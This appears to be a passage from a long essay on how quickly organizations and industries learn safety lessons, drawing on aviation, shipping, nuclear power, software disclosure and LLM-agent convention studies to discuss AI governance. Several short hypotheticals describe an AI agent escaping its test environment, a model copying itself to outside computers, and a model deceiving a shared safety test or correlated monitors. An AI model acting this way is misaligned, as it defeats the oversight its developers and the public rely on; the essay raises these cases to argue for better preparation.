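AI systems may also develop conventions with each other. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of 24 language-model agents play a version of the naming game. Each agent chose from ten letters, with a memory of its last five encounters, and had no information that it belonged to a group. Three of the four models settled on one letter by round 15. Populations of up to 200 agents needed about the same number of rounds.

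Testing one agent at a time did not reveal which convention a population would adopt. When choosing between Q and M, individual agents showed no significant preference on their first move, yet the populations favoured one of the letters. The bias appeared after agents began to respond to their successes and failures. A developer who tests each agent separately could therefore miss a bias that appears only when many of them interact.

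Committed minorities had very different effects from those in the human groups. The share of committed agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2% (one agent out of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. In another model, the agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have read about the naming game during training and could be repeating what they read. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues defend their conclusions but accept that more work is needed. The tipping points varied widely, which counts against simple imitation, because agents copying the human experiment would probably switch at around 25%. But training may still have taught them to match their partners. The models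 date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

If newer agents behave similarly, they could adopt a good or harmful practice in minutes. That speed would make D, the time it takes the danger to change, much shorter, and people would have to notice and correct a harmful practice while it was still spreading.

### Rare disasters and lucky escapes

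Even when people have time to learn, experience can mislead them about rare disasters. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev gave 100 students choices between two gambles. Half of them read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others sampled the outcomes by clicking two buttons as often as they liked, without winning or losing anything, and then made one choice that counted.

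In one choice, students could either lose 3 for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling.

Much of the difference came from small samples. Students typically made about 15 draws in all, or seven or eight from each button. Someone who makes seven draws has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time, and a 93% chance of never seeing one that occurs 1% of the time. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues, covering more than 6,000 participants, confirmed the gap between reading and sampling and found that small samples were its largest cause.

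This matters for the condition that failures be visible, because decentralized learning relies heavily on experience. If ten developers run seven trials each and share the results, their chance of missing a danger that occurs in 10% of trials falls from 48% to less than 0.1%, but their chance of missing one that occurs in 1% of trials is still about 49%. Developers would have to learn about an irreversible danger from a description, such as an argument or a test result, and trust that description over their own good record.

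A near miss could provide the missing evidence, but people often read it as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and space industry workers, including NASA employees, to judge a manager who had skipped some checks on an unmanned space mission under time pressure. In one version of the story, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived by luck. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission.

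Participants judged a manager who got lucky about as favourably as one who succeeded, and much better than one who lost the spacecraft, although all three had made the same decisions. In another task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might damage it. Those who knew about earlier lucky escapes were more willing to drive on, even though they had the same estimate of the chance of damage as everyone else.

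Participants faced no danger, and a spacecraft engineer with weeks to examine the flaw might have drawn a better lesson. Still, the result weakens the hope that smaller AI failures will teach people what they need to know before a final one. If an AI agent escaped its test environment but did no damage only because it happened to lack a password, its developer could wrongly conclude that the safeguards had worked.

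People's response to a near miss can depend on how it is described. In later experiments, published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. People who write incident reports may therefore do more good by explaining how close the agent came to causing serious damage than by noting only that nobody was hurt.

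## Field studies of organizations that cannot afford a first failure

Participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments only imagined being responsible for a spacecraft. Other researchers have observed people who do dangerous work every day to find out whether an organization can learn to prevent disasters without first having one.

The best-known of these studies began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts wanted to know why some organizations that run hazardous technology have so few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations and first studied air traffic control, a California utility's electricity grid, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Researchers later added nuclear power plants. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls an interest in groups that might not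 get another try after their first error.

### Catching mistakes on a flight deck

A jet landing on a carrier stops by catching a cable with a hook on its tail. Before each landing, crew members set the four engines that control the cables to match the plane's weight and speed. A setting that is too heavy for the plane can tear out its hook, and one that is too light can let it roll off the deck into the sea. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how crews avoid these errors. Separate teams set each engine by hand, two control stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship listen in. Experienced crew members pay little attention to most of the talk but react almost instantly to anything that departs from the routine.

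By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 of these landings with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. The earlier formula for clean records rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 83,000 landings. An AI developer could never collect that much evidence from releasing models, but it might from supervising AI agents, which can carry out thousands of similar tasks a day. Navy crews did not document the wrong settings they corrected in time, so nobody could say how many near misses there had been.

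Events on an aircraft carrier's flight deck move too fast for anyone to ask permission, so even the lowest-ranking sailor must stop flight operations if he sees a danger. Nobody punishes him if he is wrong, and officers often congratulate him in public if he is right. In an incident that safety researchers often retell, a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. Officers sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool, and they commended the sailor at a formal ceremony the next day.

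Almost the entire crew changes every forty months, so training aboard the ship never stops. A typical officer is learning his present job while teaching his juniors and preparing for his next post. Rochlin and colleagues expected this turnover to be harmful. It does cause confusion, but they also credit it with preventing complacency, because new officers question old routines and long-serving petty officers have to defend them.

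Turnover also spreads good practice. Each carrier differs slightly, so its crew works out some procedures by trial and error. Sailors who move to another ship take what they learned with them, often as stories. Crews change a proven method only after some unit has demonstrated a better one. This is close to the loop of trying, comparing and copying described earlier, but it takes place inside a single organization, the Navy, which sets the ranks and regulations. Navy officers do better when their whole unit does well, so they rarely hide useful information from each other, whereas rival AI companies have more reason to hide it.

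Air traffic controllers keep wide margins, such as five miles between aircraft, to leave time to correct a mistake. In a 1991 article, La Porte and Paula Consolini reported that when traffic builds up, colleagues gather around a busy controller to watch for trouble, and supervisors defer to whoever understands the situation best.

Weick (1987), in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, argued that as technologies become more complex, the people running them need better communication and more delegated responsibility. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, used the term "collective mindfulness" for what people in reliable organizations do from moment to moment, such as treating a small error as a possible sign of a larger problem. On this view, an organization has to keep re-creating its reliability and can lose it quickly. In 2001 the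 US submarine *Greeneville* surfaced underneath a Japanese training ship and sank it, killing nine people. As the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (2003) points out, two crew members had failed to question their captain even though their jobs required it, and the submarine's safety culture had broken down within hours.

The Berkeley studies are better at describing these practices than at proving that they work. According to *The beginnings of HRO research*, researchers called an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically many times and had not. Because the researchers chose organizations for their success, they could not tell whether less successful ones followed the same practices. Roberts adds that the researchers studied units that were not necessarily typical of the larger organizations they belonged to. The *Enterprise*, for example, had an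 excellent landing record but ran aground on a rock off San Diego.

### Accidents that come from the design

The sociologist Charles Perrow had been more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that serious accidents are bound to happen sooner or later in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that each event leads to the next too fast for anyone to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare and the staff are careful.

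Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) discuss the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. Other readings suggested that there was too much water in the system, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Each fault was minor, but the operators could not work out in time how the faults had combined.

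Perrow thought no form of management could fully meet the demands of a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled ones need everyone to follow a prepared response immediately. An aircraft carrier's flight deck is a partial answer, because its crew follows strict routines but any member can stop the work. Stopping is safe there, however, only because the planes in the air have fuel to wait or somewhere else to land.

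AI agents that work across many computer systems could have both of Perrow's properties. They can interact in ways nobody planned, and they act much faster than people can read their logs. Developers could loosen the coupling by holding risky actions until a person approves them, or by limiting how many machines an agent can reach. Either measure would make the agents slower and less useful, so competition would discourage developers from adopting it. Perrow thought some technologies were too dangerous to manage, and recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

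### Near misses with nuclear weapons

In *Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used national security archives to test both theories on the American military's handling of its nuclear forces, where one failure could have started a nuclear war. According to *The Limits of Safety*, a review of the book in a military health journal, he studied the Cuban missile crisis, the air defence command NORAD and a bomber crash in Greenland, then used later alerts to see what people had learned.

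On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases nearby. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm gave the signal for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

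Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A technician had been running a test tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. NORAD discovered the mistake only after the predicted time of impact had passed without an explosion. In November 1979, exercise data again appeared on NORAD's live screens, this time as a massive Soviet attack. NORAD then built a separate site for such tests. People had survived the first failure and understood its cause, but they took seventeen years to make this change, which could have prevented the second.

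The Air Force also kept bombers with nuclear weapons constantly in the air, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports numerous accidents in that period, including crashes and bombs dropped by mistake. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and contaminated the area. The United States ended the flights the next day, though the earlier accidents had not persuaded it to do so.

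Sagan summarises the causes in *Limits of safety*, the abstract of a later conference paper. Tight coupling lets one failure quickly cause others. Extra safety devices often share a hidden weakness, so one cause can defeat several at once. If an AI developer has three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions and fail independently, all three will miss only 0.1%. But if there is also a 2% chance that a shared flaw defeats all three, the combined failure rate is about 2.1%, roughly twenty times as high. Three monitors built on the same AI model could easily share such a flaw.

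Sagan's third cause is that members of an organization have their own interests to protect, which limits what the organization learns from accidents and near misses. Officers who expect blame have a reason to leave mistakes out of their reports. Commanders may prefer to punish an operator when the fault is in a system they designed or want to keep. Secrecy then keeps other units from hearing about the problem, and it still affects the public record. For years the American military said it had had no more than 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents, but the journalist Eric Schlosser says in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) that the official list contains errors and omits important events.

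AI companies could have similar problems, since the employees who know most about a near miss may be the ones who approved the test.

Sagan did not think the military had been incompetent. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that it did worse than people knew but better than they had any right to expect. Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* (2014) also applies Perrow's theory to nuclear alert and launch systems, and disputes the assumption that nobody has come close to using nuclear weapons since 1945.

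Decades without an accidental nuclear explosion don't settle the argument between the two schools. High-reliability researchers can credit good practice, while Perrow's followers can reply that the accident just hasn't happened yet, since his theory doesn't predict when it will. The near misses are more informative because they show that even a well-funded organization with every reason to be careful can have a serious warning and leave its cause unfixed for years.

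### What AI developers would have to do without

The reliable organizations had several advantages that frontier AI developers lack. Leveson and colleagues mention stable technical processes as one feature of such organizations. Controllers in the 1980s handled much the same kinds of aircraft from year to year, and nuclear plant operators ran the same reactor for decades. The organizations also had clear hierarchies and long experience. AI developers get a substantially different system with each new generation of models, and no common authority can tell all of them to stop.

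The carriers are a partial exception, because their technology changed a great deal. In 1946 the Navy flew propeller planes from straight decks. It later introduced jets, angled decks and new landing systems, and crews had to relearn how to launch, land, park and refuel aircraft. They had no books on how to combine the new equipment with their routines, and they could practise only at sea. People can therefore develop reliable habits around a changing technology.

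But that took years and accidents. When the Soviet Union was preparing a large new carrier in the 1980s, Rochlin and colleagues estimated that its crew would need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance. They expected some deaths along the way unless the crew was remarkably lucky. In the terms used earlier, L was several years, and the failures were survivable because a navy can lose aircraft and pilots and go on learning.

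Even an experienced crew needed its full preparation time. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose training period the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money. Its crew had to finish training during a difficult mid-ocean exercise, with visibly higher risks to people and equipment. The researchers warned that the Navy is reluctant to admit that it is not ready. An AI company that cuts two weeks of testing to meet a release date is under similar pressure, and it may not have experienced outside observers who can see the added risk.

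### Learning from what nearly happened

Near-miss reporting is meant to help organizations learn from dangerous errors before they cause an accident. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to tell other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

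The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking crews to report such events, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. Pilots, controllers and others send in reports, and NASA's staff remove the names, look for patterns and issue warnings. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but this doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

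This arrangement deals with two of Sagan's obstacles, because people have less reason to fear blame and one airline's lesson can reach the others. It can also shorten the time people need to notice and interpret a problem. But it does not oblige anyone to change a rule, and a warning would have had to reach the TWA crew within six weeks to help them.

It is hard to say how much the system has sped up learning. The reports are voluntary, so their number doesn't show how common a danger is, and flying became safer for many other reasons during the same decades. An equivalent for AI would need a host that understands the technology, has no power to punish and can keep developers' capabilities secret from their rivals. The hardest requirement may be recognising a near miss, because a developer, unlike a pilot who almost hits a mountain, may not realise how close an AI agent came to doing serious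 damage.

### Deciding on the response in advance

Reporting still depends on something having gone wrong. Kolt (2023), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, asks how governments can prepare for AI disasters that nobody has seen yet. He argues that money cannot make up for some harms, such as an attack on air traffic systems that leads to a war, so governments have to act beforehand. He proposes that they should:

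1. try to anticipate and reduce large-scale harm;
2. use several different kinds of regulation that are unlikely to fail together;
3. choose methods that still work as the use of AI grows;
4. keep testing new forms of regulation;
5. give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

The second principle addresses the problem of shared flaws. If every country relied on the same safety test, a model that could deceive that test would pass everywhere. The fourth principle resembles experimentalist governance. Kolt suggests that governments could learn faster by measuring the capabilities of leading AI systems themselves, requiring developers to disclose audit results, and protecting employees who report dangers. He admits that regulators notoriously struggle to keep up with technology. His principles set goals for governments but do not specify who should do what when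 a safeguard fails.

Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies are mostly about prevention. They cover when a company should strengthen its safeguards or hold back a model, but not how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together if those measures failed. For example, he says current policies have no explicit plan for a model that copies itself to outside computers but cannot improve itself any further. It is unclear how dangerous such a model would be, and the people involved might first discuss the problem with each other during the crisis. Mengesha attributes the lack of preparation largely to free-riding.

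His Scenario Response Registry would work like this:

1. An independent panel with changing members writes a set of possible emergencies.
2. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
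4. Participants rehearse, and the panel updates the emergencies after exercises and real incidents.

For the escaped model, a developer might plan on cloud companies shutting down the affected machines within an hour, while a cloud company plans to wait for a court order. The authority could find this conflict in the written plans months before an emergency. The public might see the list of emergencies but not the detailed plans, because those could help an attacker.

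Participants who filed good plans could get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. They might also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. Mengesha thinks a smaller version could start with only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. It could begin in one country or between a few companies, and compatible registries could link later.

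A registry could help people settle on a response faster, since they would do much of the arguing beforehand. But it would help least with emergencies the panel did not imagine, including the surprises that worry Yudkowsky. Mengesha also warns that companies might file impressive plans they cannot carry out, that participants might mistake a filed plan for real preparation, and that companies or officials might steer the choice of scenarios.

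*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) makes a related proposal based on bank regulation. Researchers who find a dangerous capability would report it to a government clearing house, which would pass it to a specialist group that already has a plan and the responsibility to act. Some safeguards would also tighten automatically. Each model would get a score, calculated by multiplying the computing power used to train it by measures of its autonomy and reach. If a company gave the same model access to twice as many outside systems, the model's score would double, and it might then need more testing or stricter isolation. This would avoid the delay of negotiating a new rule after every advance, provided the score measured the right things.

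There is little evidence so far that arrangements like these speed up learning. Kolt and Mengesha argue mainly from other fields, and Mehta only outlines how exercises could test his system. Mengesha acknowledges that countries' preparations lag behind their formal commitments under the International Health Regulations, which require them to report dangerous outbreaks. The carrier with the shortened training period suggests that rehearsal matters, but it was only one ship, and its crew was practising tasks that other crews had already mastered.

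Developers could get better evidence fairly cheaply by running the same simulated emergency with some teams that had compared plans beforehand and others that had not, and measuring how long each took to contain it. They would have to keep such exercises well away from live systems, because NORAD twice had problems when it failed to do so.

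## Regimes that learned from repeated accidents

Most industries wrote their safety rules after accidents they had never rehearsed for, sometimes after several of the same kind. The dates of the accidents and the rules show how long each lesson took to learn.

### Aviation

Governments at first responded to air crashes separately. The United States, for example, began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law. In December 1944, 52 states signed the Chicago Convention, which took effect in 1947. Its members agree on common standards through a United Nations agency, but each state enforces them at home and can announce that it will follow a different rule.

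The convention requires a country to investigate a fatal crash of a foreign aircraft on its territory, and in 1951 the members agreed on standards for these investigations. The United States later separated its investigators from its regulators, whose decisions might contribute to a crash. It set up the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1975.

The British Comet, the first passenger jet, shows why it matters to find the right cause of an accident. One broke up near Elba in January 1954. Engineers changed everything they suspected, and flights resumed in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, put a whole fuselage in a water tank, and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights until the cabin tore open. Each pressurisation had weakened the metal a little, a danger every jet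 manufacturer needed to know about.

In its 2011 report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill looked at other hazardous industries and counted 14 to 15 major airline accidents a year in the 1950s, but about four or five a year by 1991. Airlines were making ten to twenty times as many flights by then, so the risk per flight had fallen roughly thirty- to sixty-fold.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated the risk of death for airline passengers worldwide from 1968 to 2022, as MIT News reported in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024). These are university estimates, not official figures. One passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and for every 750,000 in the following decade. Over the next three decades, the number of boardings per death rose to 1.3 million, 2.7 million and 7.9 million, and it reached 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell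 by about 7% a year, which Barnett attributes to new equipment, training and the work of regulators and investigators.

That is one of the best safety records of any industry, but the same rate of improvement would be too slow for a danger that grew as fast as the one in the earlier examples. If AI systems became twice as dangerous every year and developers removed 7% of the danger each year, the danger would still grow by 86% a year.

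The lessons also spread unevenly. In 2018–2022, passengers in the countries with the weakest records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the countries with the strongest. Airlines everywhere can read the same accident reports, but some lack the money, staff or regulators to act on them.

Even countries with good safety records sometimes need a second crash before they respond adequately. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. The American regulator warned pilots about the fault within days but let the aircraft keep flying, and less than five months later another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. Boeing employees had done much of the safety approval work on the regulator's behalf. The oil spill commission had praised a similar arrangement in 2011 as a way for government and industry to share experts.

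### Shipping

When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, it was carrying more lifeboats than the law required. The British rules dated from 1894 and based the number of boats on a ship's size, but the scale stopped at 10,000 tons, and officials had not revised it as ships grew larger. The *Titanic* measured about 46,000 tons. Its lifeboats had room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, and about 1,500 died.

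Some people acted within weeks. The *Titanic*'s owners put extra lifeboats on its sister ship, the *Olympic*, whose stokers refused to sail because they did not trust the added boats. By July 1912, the US Congress had required many passenger ships to keep a radio operator on duty around the clock. Governments took longer to agree with each other. Thirteen countries signed the first convention on safety at sea in January 1914 and planned to apply it from July 1915, but the First World War prevented this. Some states adopted parts of it on their own. Countries agreed on the next convention in 1929, and it took effect in 1933, twenty-one years after the sinking.

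One quick response did harm. In July 1915 the owners of the *Eastland*, a Great Lakes passenger ship that was already unstable, added lifeboats and rafts to comply with a new American law. Later that month the ship rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. The extra weight was probably only one of the causes, but the disaster shows that applying a lesson from one kind of ship to another can be dangerous.

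Governments later found a faster way to update the treaty. Under the 1960 version, two thirds of its members had to accept an amendment, and several sets of amendments never took effect. Under the 1974 version, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough countries object. The process was still slow compared with AI development. A British ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, capsized in March 1987 after its crew sailed with the bow doors open, and 193 people died. Governments adopted a safety management code in 1993 and made it compulsory for passenger ships in 1998.

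The effect of these rules is hard to measure. Worldwide losses of large ships fell from more than 200 a year in the early 1990s to a few dozen a year by the early 2020s, but better navigation and weather forecasts also helped.

### Three Mile Island and peer inspection

Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, report that valves of the kind that stuck open at Three Mile Island in March 1979 had failed eleven times before. In 1977, a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there closed a backup valve in time. Nobody made sure that operators at other American plants learned from these cases. Many utility executives treated nuclear plants much like coal plants, and operators thought that any plant that met the formal rules was safe.

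The accident quickly changed industry leaders' minds. William Lee, a utility executive, told American regulators in March 1980 that the leaders had realised by April and May 1979 that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety (meeting transcript, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). They formally set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Three months later it had a budget of $11 million and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities.

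INPO is a private body that the utilities pay for, and it inspects their plants. As the oil spill commission described the process in 2011, an inspection worked like this:

1. About twenty people study a plant's records for two weeks and then spend two weeks on site. Roughly a third are permanent inspectors, and the others are on loan from the industry, though none of the short-term reviewers come from the utility under inspection.
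2. The plant receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5, and its managers say how they will fix any problems.
3. INPO shares useful lessons with every other plant without naming the one they came from.
4. Once a year, INPO's president reads out all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. Anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain why on the spot.

The industry's mutual insurer sees the grades, which are never made public, and charges well-graded plants less. A grade of 5 leads to a shutdown. Inspectors also bring what they learn back to their own plants, much as sailors spread good practice when they move between aircraft carriers.

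INPO needed about nine years to gain real authority. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. According to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA, a review found 431 shortfalls, and INPO's president told the owner its standards were "unacceptably low". In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, confirmed allegations that control room operators had slept on duty, as its official Thomas Murley recalled in *Briefing of Maryland Congressional Delegation Regarding the Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a recovery plan, a panel INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. After that, other utilities took INPO much more seriously.

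The summary of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of INPO, calls this self-regulation a surprising success. American plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since then, and the oil spill commission reports that collective radiation accident rates fell by a factor of six compared with the 1980s. INPO probably contributed to these improvements, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience.

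Peer inspection can still miss serious danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. In places, only a steel lining three eighths of an inch thick held in the cooling water. Employees had hidden evidence from the NRC. Blandford and May call the incident a failure of the plant's owner, the regulator and INPO, and think the owner had probably put production ahead of safety.

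### Lessons that stopped at the border

Soviet operators had warnings before a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986. An event at Leningrad in 1975 and tests at Ignalina in Lithuania in 1983, both involving reactors of the same design, had pointed to flaws in it. One flaw was that inserting the control rods, which were supposed to stop the reaction, could briefly increase the power. According to an international review that Blandford and May quote, people who received this information did not fully understand its significance and essentially ignored it.

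States took only five months to agree on a treaty requiring them to notify each other of nuclear accidents. Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to do internationally what INPO did in the United States. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and took effect in 1996. It requires governments to report on their safety measures and review each other's reports, but has no penalties for poor performance.

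WANO's members operate more than 430 reactors, according to its *Our History*. But Blandford and May say it lacks real authority and mainly shares information, with no financial reward for acting on that information.

Lessons from an accident at one nuclear plant may not protect another if nobody has to act on them. In December 1999 a storm sent water over the defences of the Le Blayais plant in France, cut off most of its power supplies and disabled some of its cooling equipment. The owner spent years reviewing the risk and raised flood protection at other French plants, at an estimated total cost of €110 million. The operator of the Fukushima plant in Japan could have learned from the flood to protect its backup power, and its own regulator had also warned it about this. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded Fukushima's backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

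Blandford and May write that people often respond to a foreign nuclear accident by saying that they don't build reactors that way, don't operate them that way, or already understand the physics. AI developers could easily say similar things about a rival's incident, since each company trains and tests its models differently. Blandford and May also found that utilities adopted lessons that made their plants run better more often than lessons that required immediate spending to prevent an uncertain disaster, which suggests that AI developers would ignore the second kind.

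### Software flaws and the threat of publication

Software security is closer to what supporters of decentralized norms have in mind, because its rules grew without a treaty or an international regulator. In the early 1990s, someone who found a flaw in a program could report it privately to the company, which might ignore it for months, or publish it, which pressured the company but also helped attackers. The Bugtraq mailing list, started in 1993, became the best-known place to publish full details. Companies called this irresponsible, and researchers replied that companies acted only when embarrassed.

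A compromise developed gradually. In 1999 MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that numbers each flaw so that people can tell they are discussing the same one. In 2000 a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after reporting them to the company. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014, and many other researchers now use it.

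The norm works without a central authority because the person who finds a flaw can impose the penalty alone. Companies know that if they miss the deadline, their customers and attackers will both learn about the flaw. Google's Project Zero reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. These figures cover only one team's reports, and companies may respond faster to Google than to an unknown researcher.

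It still took twenty-one years to get from Bugtraq to the 90-day deadline, even though researchers were finding new flaws all the time. A fix also doesn't protect a computer until someone installs it. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to spread through computers that nobody had updated, including many in British hospitals. CVE also depends on funding from the US government, which came within about a day of running out in April 2025 before officials extended it.

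Disclosure deadlines work when the company can repair the flaw and society can survive its publication. If a researcher finds that an AI model helps people make a pathogen, publishing the details could cause the harm the researcher wants to prevent. A developer also can't repair a model whose weights it has already published.

### How long each lesson took

The US Navy is a comparison case in which a single authority is in charge. According to the oil spill commission, the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. In 1963 the *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board after a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Within 54 days, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE. One group of officers manages a submarine's cost and schedule, a second approves the designs the first may choose from, and a third checks compliance, so no group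 can trade safety for speed on its own.

| Case | Accidents or warnings first | First rule or body | Wide adoption | Measured gain | Who made the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Many crashes over several decades | 1926 in the US; Chicago Convention, 1944 | 1947, with investigation standards in 1951 | 39 times fewer deaths per boarding between 1968–1977 and 2018–2022 | States, through common standards |
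| Ocean liners | *Titanic*, 1912 | Convention of 1914, which never took full effect | 1933 | No clear measure | States, with some companies acting first |
| US submarines | About 16 losses, 1915–1963 | SUBSAFE, 1963 | As the Navy certified each submarine | No certified submarine lost by 2011 | One navy |
| US nuclear plants | 11 valve failures, then Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO, 1979 | About 1988, when INPO had gained authority | Radiation accident rates down by a factor of six since the 1980s | Utilities, with a regulator behind them |
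| Nuclear plants worldwide | Warnings in 1975 and 1983, then Chernobyl, 1986 | WANO, 1989 | 1996, when the 1994 convention took effect | Hard to separate from better designs | Operators and states |
| Software flaws | Many flaws and disputes from the early 1990s | CVE, 1999 | After the 90-day deadline of 2014 | Average repair time down from about 80 to 52 days in three years | Researchers and companies |

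Getting a rule widely adopted usually took much longer than founding an organisation or signing a treaty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) existed nine months after Three Mile Island but took nine years to become powerful. Wide adoption took ten years after Chernobyl in international nuclear safety, and about twenty-one years each for ocean liners and software. American fruit growers took a similar time to stop poisoning bees.

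The Navy responded fastest, and it didn't have to persuade rivals. But even under central command, it lost about sixteen submarines before it created SUBSAFE. A hierarchy can adopt a lesson quickly once its leaders accept it, but they may take decades to accept it.

### Why INPO was quick

INPO started quickly partly because it needed only a small number of chief executives to agree. In 2011, 26 utilities ran all 104 American reactors. Utility executives also expected to suffer for each other's mistakes, because a second serious accident could have turned the public against every plant. Lee told the NRC that utilities now understood how much they depended on one another.

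The law also gave them a financial reason. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any plant once the damage exceeds the first layer of insurance. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made utilities realise they were insuring each other, and that this drove them to create INPO. The mutual insurer later made INPO membership a condition of cover unless a utility could show equally good oversight, and no utility has ever left INPO.

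INPO also had the NRC behind it. INPO's inspectors criticised Peach Bottom for years, but it was the NRC that ordered the plant to close. The NRC therefore served as the kind of penalty default experimentalists want, because utilities that ignored their peers could expect worse from the government.

INPO had two other advantages that receive less attention. First, most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a careless rival. President Carter also urged the agencies that set electricity prices to let utilities recover safety spending promptly. Second, INPO could borrow from the US Navy, which already knew how to run reactors safely. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

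Offshore oil companies had many accidents but few of these advantages. Between 1996 and 2009, operators in the Gulf of Mexico reported 79 accidents in which they lost control of a well. Their main standard-setter, the American Petroleum Institute, was also their lobbyist. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already do. The institute also helped delay a rule requiring companies to show they had a complete system for managing safety. Britain had adopted a similar approach after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. The United States followed only in September 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

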